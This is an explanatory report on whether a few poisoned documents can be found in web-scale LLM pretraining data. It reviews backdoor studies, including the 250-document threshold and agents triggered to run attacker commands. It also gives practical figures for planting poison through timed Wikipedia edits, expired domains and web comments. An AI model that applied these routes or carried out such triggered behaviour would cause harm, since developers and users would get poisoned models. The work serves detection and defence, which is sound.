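# Can a few poisoned documents be found in a web-scale pretraining corpus?

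## Poisoned training data and the problem of finding it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants material in a machine-learning system's training data, and the finished system then behaves in a way its developers never intended. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its glossary of attacks on machine learning, defines poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because so much of their training text comes from the public web. Anthropic, which makes Claude, points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of writing training data.

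An attacker may not need many documents to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted hidden behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters with as few as 250 documents (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Current models learn from trillions of words, and whether anyone could find 250 documents among them depends first on what the text is and how a model learns from it.

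### How developers make a pretraining corpus

A language model's pretraining corpus is the text it first trains on. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published snapshots of the web since 2007, each with billions of pages. Paris et al. (2026) note in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Likewise, an attacker's page that the crawler misses cannot poison a corpus built from that crawl.

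A raw snapshot makes poor training material because each page arrives as code, with menus, adverts and footers around the main text. A program first extracts that text. Developers then filter out unwanted documents and remove copies, a step called deduplication. For its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI started with 104 snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Its filters removed sites on a blocklist, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

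The Olmo team removed duplicates in three passes. The first computed a hash of every document (a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts) and removed exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents. The second removed pages that differed only in a header or a few lines, leaving 9.8 billion. The third cut long passages that recurred across the collection, leaving 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these documents by topic and quality, dropped the weaker ones and repeated the best up to seven times. A page in the collection may therefore enter training several times, once or not at all.

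Developers disagree about how much to deduplicate and filter. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tried removing duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots at once, but a model trained on the result did hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better, so they built FineWeb that way. It can therefore contain many copies of a page that stayed online for years. The choice of filter matters as much. In *CuraWeb* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared two sets of rules on 39.1 billion documents. A traditional set kept 12.7 billion, while their own more lenient set kept 34.2 billion.

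These filtering rules measure whether a text is well formed, informative, in the right language and free of adult or toxic content. Hardly any are designed to find poison. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a recent model, describes a blocklist of known malicious domains and a classifier for sensitive content, which are a little closer to security checks. Neither tests for documents that would plant a behaviour in a model, although the filters will accidentally remove some poisoned pages.

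### How a model learns from the corpus

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) compares pretraining to a guessing game in which the model predicts each token of a real text in turn. After each prediction, the model receives the correct token and changes slightly so that this token becomes more likely next time.

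The prediction is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is a number for how badly the prediction turned out, and the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p(correct token)

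If the text goes on with "all", the loss is about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is about 2.5.

What changes is the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions. There are a great many of them; Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. Training moves every parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

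new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far the parameters move in each update, called a gradient step. Developers average the gradient over a batch of many documents before each step, and pretraining consists of a very large number of steps. The parameters contain no record of which document moved them, which is a good part of why it is hard to trace a behaviour to its source.

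Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Attackers can poison that data too, but it is easier to search, because a fine-tuning set may have hundreds of thousands of examples while a pretraining corpus has billions of documents.

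### Backdoors and triggers

A poisoned document is one that somebody has planted in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A gradient step lowers the loss on a poisoned document just as it does on any other, and if enough documents share a pattern, the model learns it.

The most concerning pattern is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters or some circumstance. Souly and colleagues studied a harmless backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took the model from partway through its training and continued the training with poisoned documents in the mix. The resulting model responded to ordinary English prompts in English but switched to German when a particular code phrase appeared. They reported the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered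 prompts that produce the planted behaviour, and also checked how the model behaved without the trigger.

Without the code phrase, very little happened. One of the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean original on each of eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A tester who doesn't know the code phrase is unlikely to type it, and will see an ordinary model. The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase, either. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for telling poisoned models from clean ones, includes models triggered by a style of writing.

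### An example corpus

The calculations here assume an example corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 15 billion documents, or 1,000 tokens per document. This is the size of FineWeb, and the average document length is realistic, similar to the full Olmo 3 collection, which has 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, or about 930 tokens per document. The example corpus is not especially large, since JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on 20.7 trillion tokens.

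Now put 250 poisoned documents into it. The poison count is 250, and the poison rate, their share of the whole, is

250 / 15,000,000,000 = 1 / 60,000,000

or one document in 60 million. Someone who looked at one document every second, day and night, would need about 475 years to get through the corpus and would come across a poisoned one roughly every two years.

The poisoned documents are just as sparse during training. Penedo and colleagues used batches of about 2 million tokens for their test models. At that size, one pass through the example corpus takes 7.5 million gradient steps of about 2,000 documents each. The 250 poisoned documents can appear in at most 250 of those steps, or one in 30,000, and the other 1,999 or so documents in such a step are ordinary text.

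### What the searcher knows

Reviews tend to sort defences by when they act. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, separates defences that clean the data before training from those that work during training and those that inspect the finished model. For someone searching a corpus, how much they know at the start matters at least as much, and this leads to three rather different situations.

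Before training, there is no model whose bad behaviour could guide the search, so the developer must look for poisoned documents without knowing what they look like or whether the corpus contains any. Removing a poisoned document at this stage is easy and fully effective, because a document left out of training cannot affect the model.

Finding poisoned documents is a much better defined task after training, once the trigger is known. Suppose a user reports that a certain word makes the model answer in German. The developer can reproduce the fault and use the prompt and output as a query to look for the training documents that caused it.

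After training, a developer who does not know the trigger has the corpus, the model and perhaps a suspicion, but no bad output to trace back to the poisoned documents. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes this problem for text classifiers, where the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off, has no trusted clean model for comparison, and sees normal results on normal inputs. The developer must either search the corpus without a bad output to start from or wait until someone discovers the backdoor.

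Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, while the defender can examine both the data and the trained model afterwards. But deleting a document from the corpus does not change a model that has already learned from it, and training again takes a lot of time and computing power. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to train on as many as 1,024 specialised processors.

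### Finding one document and finding them all

Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of the poisoned documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it flags that are poisoned. If the example corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, and a method flags 1,000 documents of which 200 are poisoned, its recall is 200/250, or 80%, and its precision is 200/1,000, or 20%.

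High precision is hard to reach when the target is this rare. On the example corpus, a detector that catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags only one clean document in a thousand would flag 15 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, so about one flag in 60,000 would be right. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only one in every 60 million clean documents. Li and colleagues report 90% precision for the rule filter in CuraWeb, but that filter looks for low-quality pages and discards about one document in eight, and high precision is easier to reach when the target is common.

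Low precision matters less for filtering a corpus than for investigating an attack. A developer who is still assembling a corpus could discard all 15 million flagged documents and lose only 0.1% of it, far less than ordinary filters remove. But an investigator who wants to know what the poisoned documents do and who planted them cannot read 15 million pages.

The recall a search needs depends on its purpose. One confirmed poisoned document is enough to show that somebody tampered with the corpus, and it may lead to others by revealing the trigger or the source website. Making the corpus safe to train on requires removing enough poisoned documents that the attack fails. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. If an attacker plants 500 and a search removes half of them, the remaining 250 could still be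 enough.

Suppose, as a rough rule, that a corpus is safe once no more than 100 poisoned documents are left. If N documents were planted, a defender then needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/N, which is 60% for 250 documents, 80% for 500 and 90% for 1,000. The threshold comes from experiments on simple behaviours and fairly small models, so it may not hold more widely. A defender also does not know N, and so cannot tell from the number of poisoned documents removed, say 200, whether the job is nearly done.

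There are four main approaches to finding the poison. One is to trace it with influence scores, which estimate from gradients how much each training document changed the model's loss on a query. Another is to look for documents that resemble the query, using either text search for shared words and exact strings or similarity search, which compares numerical representations of the texts. A third is to screen out suspect documents before training starts. The last is to try to recover the trigger from the model before searching the corpus.

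## How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by its poison rate, the share of training data that is poisoned. Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose attack Souly and colleagues later used, assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, large models are fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to write more poisoned documents to match. In the example corpus, 0.1% is 15 million documents. But if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the corpus grows, and every clean document the developer adds makes the poison harder to find.

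### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio developers call Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how best to use a given amount of computing power. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest corpus was 6 billion tokens. For each of the eight pairings of model and corpus, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

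The planted behaviour was a simple one: after the trigger, the model should write gibberish. The team could measure this during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity, which is the loss in another form:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

If every token of a passage has a probability of 1/20, the passage has a perplexity of 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high. The team had each model continue 300 test passages, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text was visibly incoherent.

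With either 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100, and the team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold lies somewhere in that range.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's training data works out as

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

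For the 600-million-parameter model, the same 420,000 tokens were 0.0035% of the training data. The poison rate fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared after about the same fraction of training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Because models of every size had trained on half of the poisoned documents by the halfway point, they learned the backdoor after a similar number of those documents, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

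### Count against rate

Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to stop making sense. Switching languages is a more specific behavior, and Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that triggers it in Pythia to test whether the arrangement of poisoned documents affects the attack. They varied the share of poisoned documents within a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). In runs of 300 steps, they varied the overall poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned documents at Pythia's batch size of 1,024. At every poison rate, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on so far.

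Concentrating the poisoned documents in a few batches made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned documents, and that putting many in one batch uses them up in a single step. If so, a real attacker would avoid this problem without extra effort, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus almost never share a batch.

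The amount of clean text a model had already trained on also made little difference. The team took Pythia checkpoints from early, middle and late in training, set the same learning rate for all three, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned documents. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,000 documents. That is far more than 250, but these batches had the highest possible density of poison.

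Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, mixing the poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the language-switching attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

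The title of their paper has the words "near-constant" in it, and a formula they fitted to the Llama results gives an idea of how near. With n examples in the dataset and β of them poisoned,

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The paper warns that small changes to the data can produce a different formula, so it shouldn't be extrapolated to trillions of tokens. The formula fitted for Pythia didn't include dataset size at all. The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its original value in the GPT-3.5 experiments raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

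A later experiment by another group supports the same conclusion, although the group reports its results by poisoning rate. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short texts that favoured one company over a rival. The texts contained no trigger, so this is poisoning without a backdoor. The researchers then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

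Each model in this experiment trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poison rate the larger models saw more poisoned tokens. When the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens, their preferences rose by similar amounts, even though the larger model had a tenth of the poison rate. At a rate of 0.01%, the smaller model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens and its preference rose by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, the larger model saw about 284,000 and its preference rose by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison in each, the rises were 18.6 points for the smaller model and 17.6 for the larger.

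*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples, not their share, determined whether a backdoor took hold, in this case when fine-tuning a tool-using agent. The task was harder and the threshold was higher, and in 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

Clean data may help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German after a trigger. The poisoned examples alone had no effect. When the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and never on prompts without it. In datasets of 30,000 examples each, the attack worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned and failed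 when all of them were.

Their explanation is that a model trained only on the poison cannot learn whether the behaviour depends on the trigger or the task, since the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger let the model separate them. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, so it is hard to say how much of this carries over to a mixed pretraining corpus. Anyone investigating a suspicious batch of documents could mistake real poison for harmless text if they trained a model on the batch alone.

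*Hubble* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It describes models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with test passages inserted. Its main experiment shows that a model memorises an inserted passage less well when the corpus around it is larger, an effect the paper calls dilution. This doesn't refute Souly and colleagues, because reciting a passage is different from linking a trigger to a behaviour. But it is a good reason not to assume that, for everything an attacker might plant, the same number of documents is enough at every corpus size.

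Theory doesn't yet settle how few poisoned documents are enough. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes exactly what happens in a very small classifier when an attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of one class of examples and mislabels them. If the classifier cannot learn new internal features, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who cuts the poison rate by a factor of 100 needs a trigger 10 times stronger. If it can learn new features, the strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3 times stronger.

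This helps to explain why such tiny poison rates can work in networks that learn their own features, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formula still requires a fixed share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger while the share fell 22-fold.

General damage to a model does seem to depend on the poison rate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted much larger shares of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If that pattern holds at very low rates, a few hundred documents in a huge corpus would do almost no general damage. A developer monitoring the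 overall loss would then see nothing unusual, even if the backdoor worked perfectly.

### What survives further training

A backdoor is of limited use to an attacker unless it survives training after pretraining. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after the last poisoned data, the attack success rate slowly fell. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took much longer than the one before. The speed of the decline also varied with how they had arranged the poisoned data, for reasons they could not explain.

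Clean training also made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by chance. At first, some of the poisoned models also switched language after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon stopped this, but much of the real backdoor remained.

In fine-tuning the decay was stronger. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples train directly against the planted behaviour. Developers can do this for harmful requests by training models to refuse them, but they can't do it for every odd behaviour an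 attacker might choose.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed poison all the way from the pretraining corpus to a finished agent, a model that carries out commands on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then put every model through clean fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

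The team compared ordinary trigger text, which can turn up in a user's own request, with a rare trigger string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. They gave each agent about 1,000 prompts, tried each prompt 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if the agent took the planted action at least once. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent took the action on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary text and on 10.5% with the rare string.

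Those figures are averages over three seeds, and the rare-string results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The averages also depend heavily on the 32 tries. On a single try, they were 50.9% and 1.8%. The 32-try figures are a reasonable measure of the danger, because an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly may need only one success, but they aren't comparable to ordinary attack success rates. Both results also come from the more effective of two designs for the poisoned documents. With the other design, the agents took the action on 3.2% and 0.0% of prompts, so the number of poisoned documents alone is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

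This backdoor worked much more often after fine-tuning. After pretraining alone, the 4-billion-parameter models took the planted action on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary text, and in one seed on only 1.3%. Fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and the two later stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the conversation format used in the test, which the pretrained model had not yet learned. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that works well in the finished product.

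All of this is at 0.1%, which is about 500,000 documents and a long way from a few hundred. To see how far the number could fall, the team repeated the rare-string experiment at 4 billion parameters with less poison, using one seed:

| Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Prompts with the planted action in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

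The seed they used happened to have the highest result at 0.1%, so the fall to 1.4% starts from 20.0%, not the average of 10.5%. The bottom two rows represent 8 and 14 successes on 1,000 prompts each, and the difference is probably noise. The effect looks real, because the same agents never took the action on the same tasks without the trigger. In further single runs, 250 documents produced no planted actions at any of the three model sizes.

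These documents were much shorter than the 250 in Souly and colleagues, which helps explain why the two results appear to conflict. At a rate of 0.0005%, the 2,500 poisoned documents made up 500,000 of 100 billion tokens, or 200 tokens each, against 1,680 in Souly and colleagues. Measured in tokens, the run with 2,500 documents is therefore the fair comparison with their 250, and it did leave a faint backdoor, after far more training and with a harder behaviour to learn.

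These low-dose runs can't establish whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for agents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the planted action appeared on 0.6% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% for the one with 1.7 billion and 0.8% for the one with 4 billion. The corpora also differed in size, but no simple rule about number or share produces that pattern. Elsewhere in the study, changing only the random seed made a large difference.

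### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 0.6-billion-parameter agent produced the planted action on 13.1% of prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent on 51.9%, and the largest on 92.7%. All three were trained on the same corpus with the same amount of poison, so model size is the likely cause.

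Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning their models on clean chat and safety data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference (7.4 of 18.6 points), while the two largest kept less than 15%. The larger models had seen more poison, so too little poison cannot explain the difference. However, the effects remaining in the two largest models are small, at 0.9 and 2.6 points, and were measured on 20 test items for each pair of companies.

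| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 13 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Planted behaviour | gibberish | running a command | preferring one company |
| Trigger | yes | yes | no |
| Measure | rise in perplexity | at least one success in 32 tries | more probable of two statements |
| Training after pretraining | none in the main runs | three clean stages | fine-tuning |
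| Larger models | equally vulnerable | more vulnerable | keep less after fine-tuning |

The trigger may be the most important difference. Ordinary fine-tuning examples seldom contain a trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the behaviour that follows it. A preference with no trigger affects every relevant answer, and fine-tuning can remove it along with other habits learned from the web. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can tie a behaviour more tightly to its trigger, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation by planting both kinds of behaviour in the same models. The sizes also barely overlap, so the two trends could be different parts of a single curve.

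Older results are also mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang's team found that a denial-of-service backdoor survived later training, while one for harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they planted theirs after pretraining. Hu and colleagues misread Souly and colleagues when they cite that study as evidence that such backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training. The study's only safety training was the stand-in, which removed most of the effect.

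### From the experiments to a current model

The example corpus is 58 times larger than the largest one in the 250-document experiments. Souly and colleagues also used at most 40 training tokens per parameter, whereas a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the whole example corpus would get more than 1,100. They expect attacks to become easier as models grow, because the attacker has more pages to target but doesn't need more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues likewise expect the largest and most capable models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, though both forecasts are based on much smaller models.

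One reason for doubt is that a model might forget much of what it learned from one poisoned document before it trains on the next. In a 260-billion-token run with batches of 2 million tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 520 steps apart. In the example corpus the gap is 30,000 steps, and the Pythia backdoors had already begun to fade after a few thousand clean steps. Larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the forgetting, but the published experiments cannot show which effect is larger at that scale.

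It is also unclear whether these results extend to more complex behaviours. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, limits the result to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous action, but their command was still a fixed string that the model only had to reproduce. This leaves open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as a coding agent adding a different subtle flaw to each program.

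The evidence is weakest for full post-training, which is everything developers do to a model between pretraining and release. None of these studies shows that an attack using 250 documents survives it. The closest result is a 1.4% success rate from 2,500 documents in one run. Commercial developers also fine-tune on much more data than Hu and colleagues did, and many train on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning. The effect of that extra stage on the poison is unknown.

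Whether an attack depends on the count of poisoned documents or on their rate affects how many there are to find in a corpus. Suppose an attacker wanted to repeat that faint 2,500-document result in the example corpus. If the count matters, there are 2,500 documents to find, or one in 6 million. If the rate matters, the attacker needs 0.0005% of 15 trillion tokens, which is 75 million tokens or 375,000 documents of the same length, about one in 40,000. These figures include only the documents that reach training. An attacker would have to plant many more, since Graf and colleagues estimate that crawling and filtering remove most of them.

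## How poisoned text reaches a training corpus

Souly and colleagues could add their 250 documents directly to the training data. A real attacker has to get text onto a page that a crawler visits, and the text must then get through extraction, deduplication and filtering. The route matters to anyone who later searches the corpus, because it determines whether a poisoned document is a whole page written by the attacker or one comment under somebody else's article, and whether any record of its origin exists.

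### Pages that change at the right moment

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison a dataset when the attacker knows in advance which pages it will include. One targets datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Makers of large image collections often publish only a list because the images are too bulky or legally awkward to share, and each user then downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it.

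For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. In a test on a local copy, replacing 1,000 images per target made a newly trained model mislabel the chosen image for 60% of the targets. The COYO-700M list took nearly a year to compile, and by the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for under $1,000 in total.

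This route matters less for text. Common Crawl stores each page's content when it visits, so developers who build a corpus from the same snapshot start with the same pages.

An attacker can get poisoned text into a training corpus by editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and developers train on those instead of the live site. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if the article is copied first, the bad version stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. They compared these times with 18 months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, and estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would have ended up in the snapshot.

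The paper also expresses this as 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, which assumes that an attacker could edit every article without being blocked. The authors don't expect that to happen. The figure is more useful as a success rate per edit, because it gives the number of edits needed for 250 poisoned articles:

250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,800 edits

The snapshot takes nearly a day, and editors would probably notice thousands of malicious edits in that time. An investigator could also use the public edit history to find articles that changed just before the snapshot and changed back soon after. Wikipedias in other languages may be easier targets. Of the 35 in the study, 22 had a higher estimate than the English one, and the highest was 25.3%.

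Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, so users can reject images that have changed, but three large datasets released after the paper first appeared did not have them. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, though the paper reports no change to the snapshots. The team also checked two image datasets for signs that anyone had already poisoned them through expired domains, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show adverts.

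### From a public comment to a training document

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection. Graf and colleagues studied comments left on other people's pages, a route that covers far more of the web. They estimated the chance that an attempt to comment on a random crawled page would put poisoned text into a finished corpus, and split that estimate into three stages.

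The first stage is finding a page that takes comments. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. Next, they replaced real comments with planted ones in the stored copies and ran the program that extracts the main text, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Last came the Olmo 3 filters. The general rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of the rest, which makes 5.5% for the whole stage. Multiplying the three stages gives

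0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

and the number of pages an attacker would have to try for 250 surviving documents is

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

This number includes the 96.6% of crawled pages that have no comments, so the attacker would post on only 3.4% of the 190,000, or a little over 6,000 pages.

However, another count by the same team found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the 190,000 would rise to about 820,000. The team also worked with stored pages and local test sites, where no moderator or spam filter could interfere. But they tested only one developer's filters, and a more lenient set, such as the one behind CuraWeb, might let more through.

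There is a bigger problem with applying the 250-document threshold here. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas the documents in the 250-document experiments averaged 1,680. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need

420,000 / 50 = 8,400 surviving comments

and would have to try more than 6 million crawled pages to get them. Neither study tested whether 250 comments this short can plant a backdoor.

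When poison is planted in a comment, a searcher also has to look for a small part of a page. A 50-token comment on a 1,000-token page is 5% of the text, and the site's owner wrote the rest. Filters score the page as a whole, which probably explains two of the team's results. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time and pages with their natural comments 7.2%, a difference the team did not consider significant. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds didn't significantly improve their survival either. The filters remove about 94% of the poisoned pages, but they also remove about 93% of the same pages without poison, so filtering reduces the amount of poison without making what remains easier to find.

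### Adverts and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that adverts placed automatically by advertising networks don't reach the corpus, although anyone can pay to show text on thousands of sites this way. Common Crawl saves the code that a site sends but does not run the scripts in it, including those that fetch adverts. Of more than 1 million advert slots on archived pages, 93% were empty placeholders, and none held a text advert.

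Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team revisited 10,000 pages with one. Most of the slots now filled, but about three-quarters held the advert in a separate frame, whose text doesn't become part of the page. Another 6% contained readable text, but this was automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code, none of it from an advertiser.

A comment that gets past the filters may still meet one more obstacle. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in 257 to 310 pages each, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages, and checked what was left:

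| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting would have ruined most of the poison in the 250-document experiments, where the planted behaviour was gibberish. At a survival rate of 1.2%, an attacker would need to plant about 21,000 such documents for 250 to survive. Rewriting does much less against false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them along with the true ones. It also protects a model only if the developer leaves the original pages out of the training data.

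### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

People already publish text for AI systems to pick up. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time when asked about them.

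Many accounts of this report treated it as proof that training data had been poisoned. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes that claim in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. A chatbot with web search can repeat an article published this morning, long before any model has trained on it.

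A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the one-third figure too. It put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to a narrow question that reliable outlets had not covered. The audit considers these gaps, or data voids, a better explanation than deliberate manipulation. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

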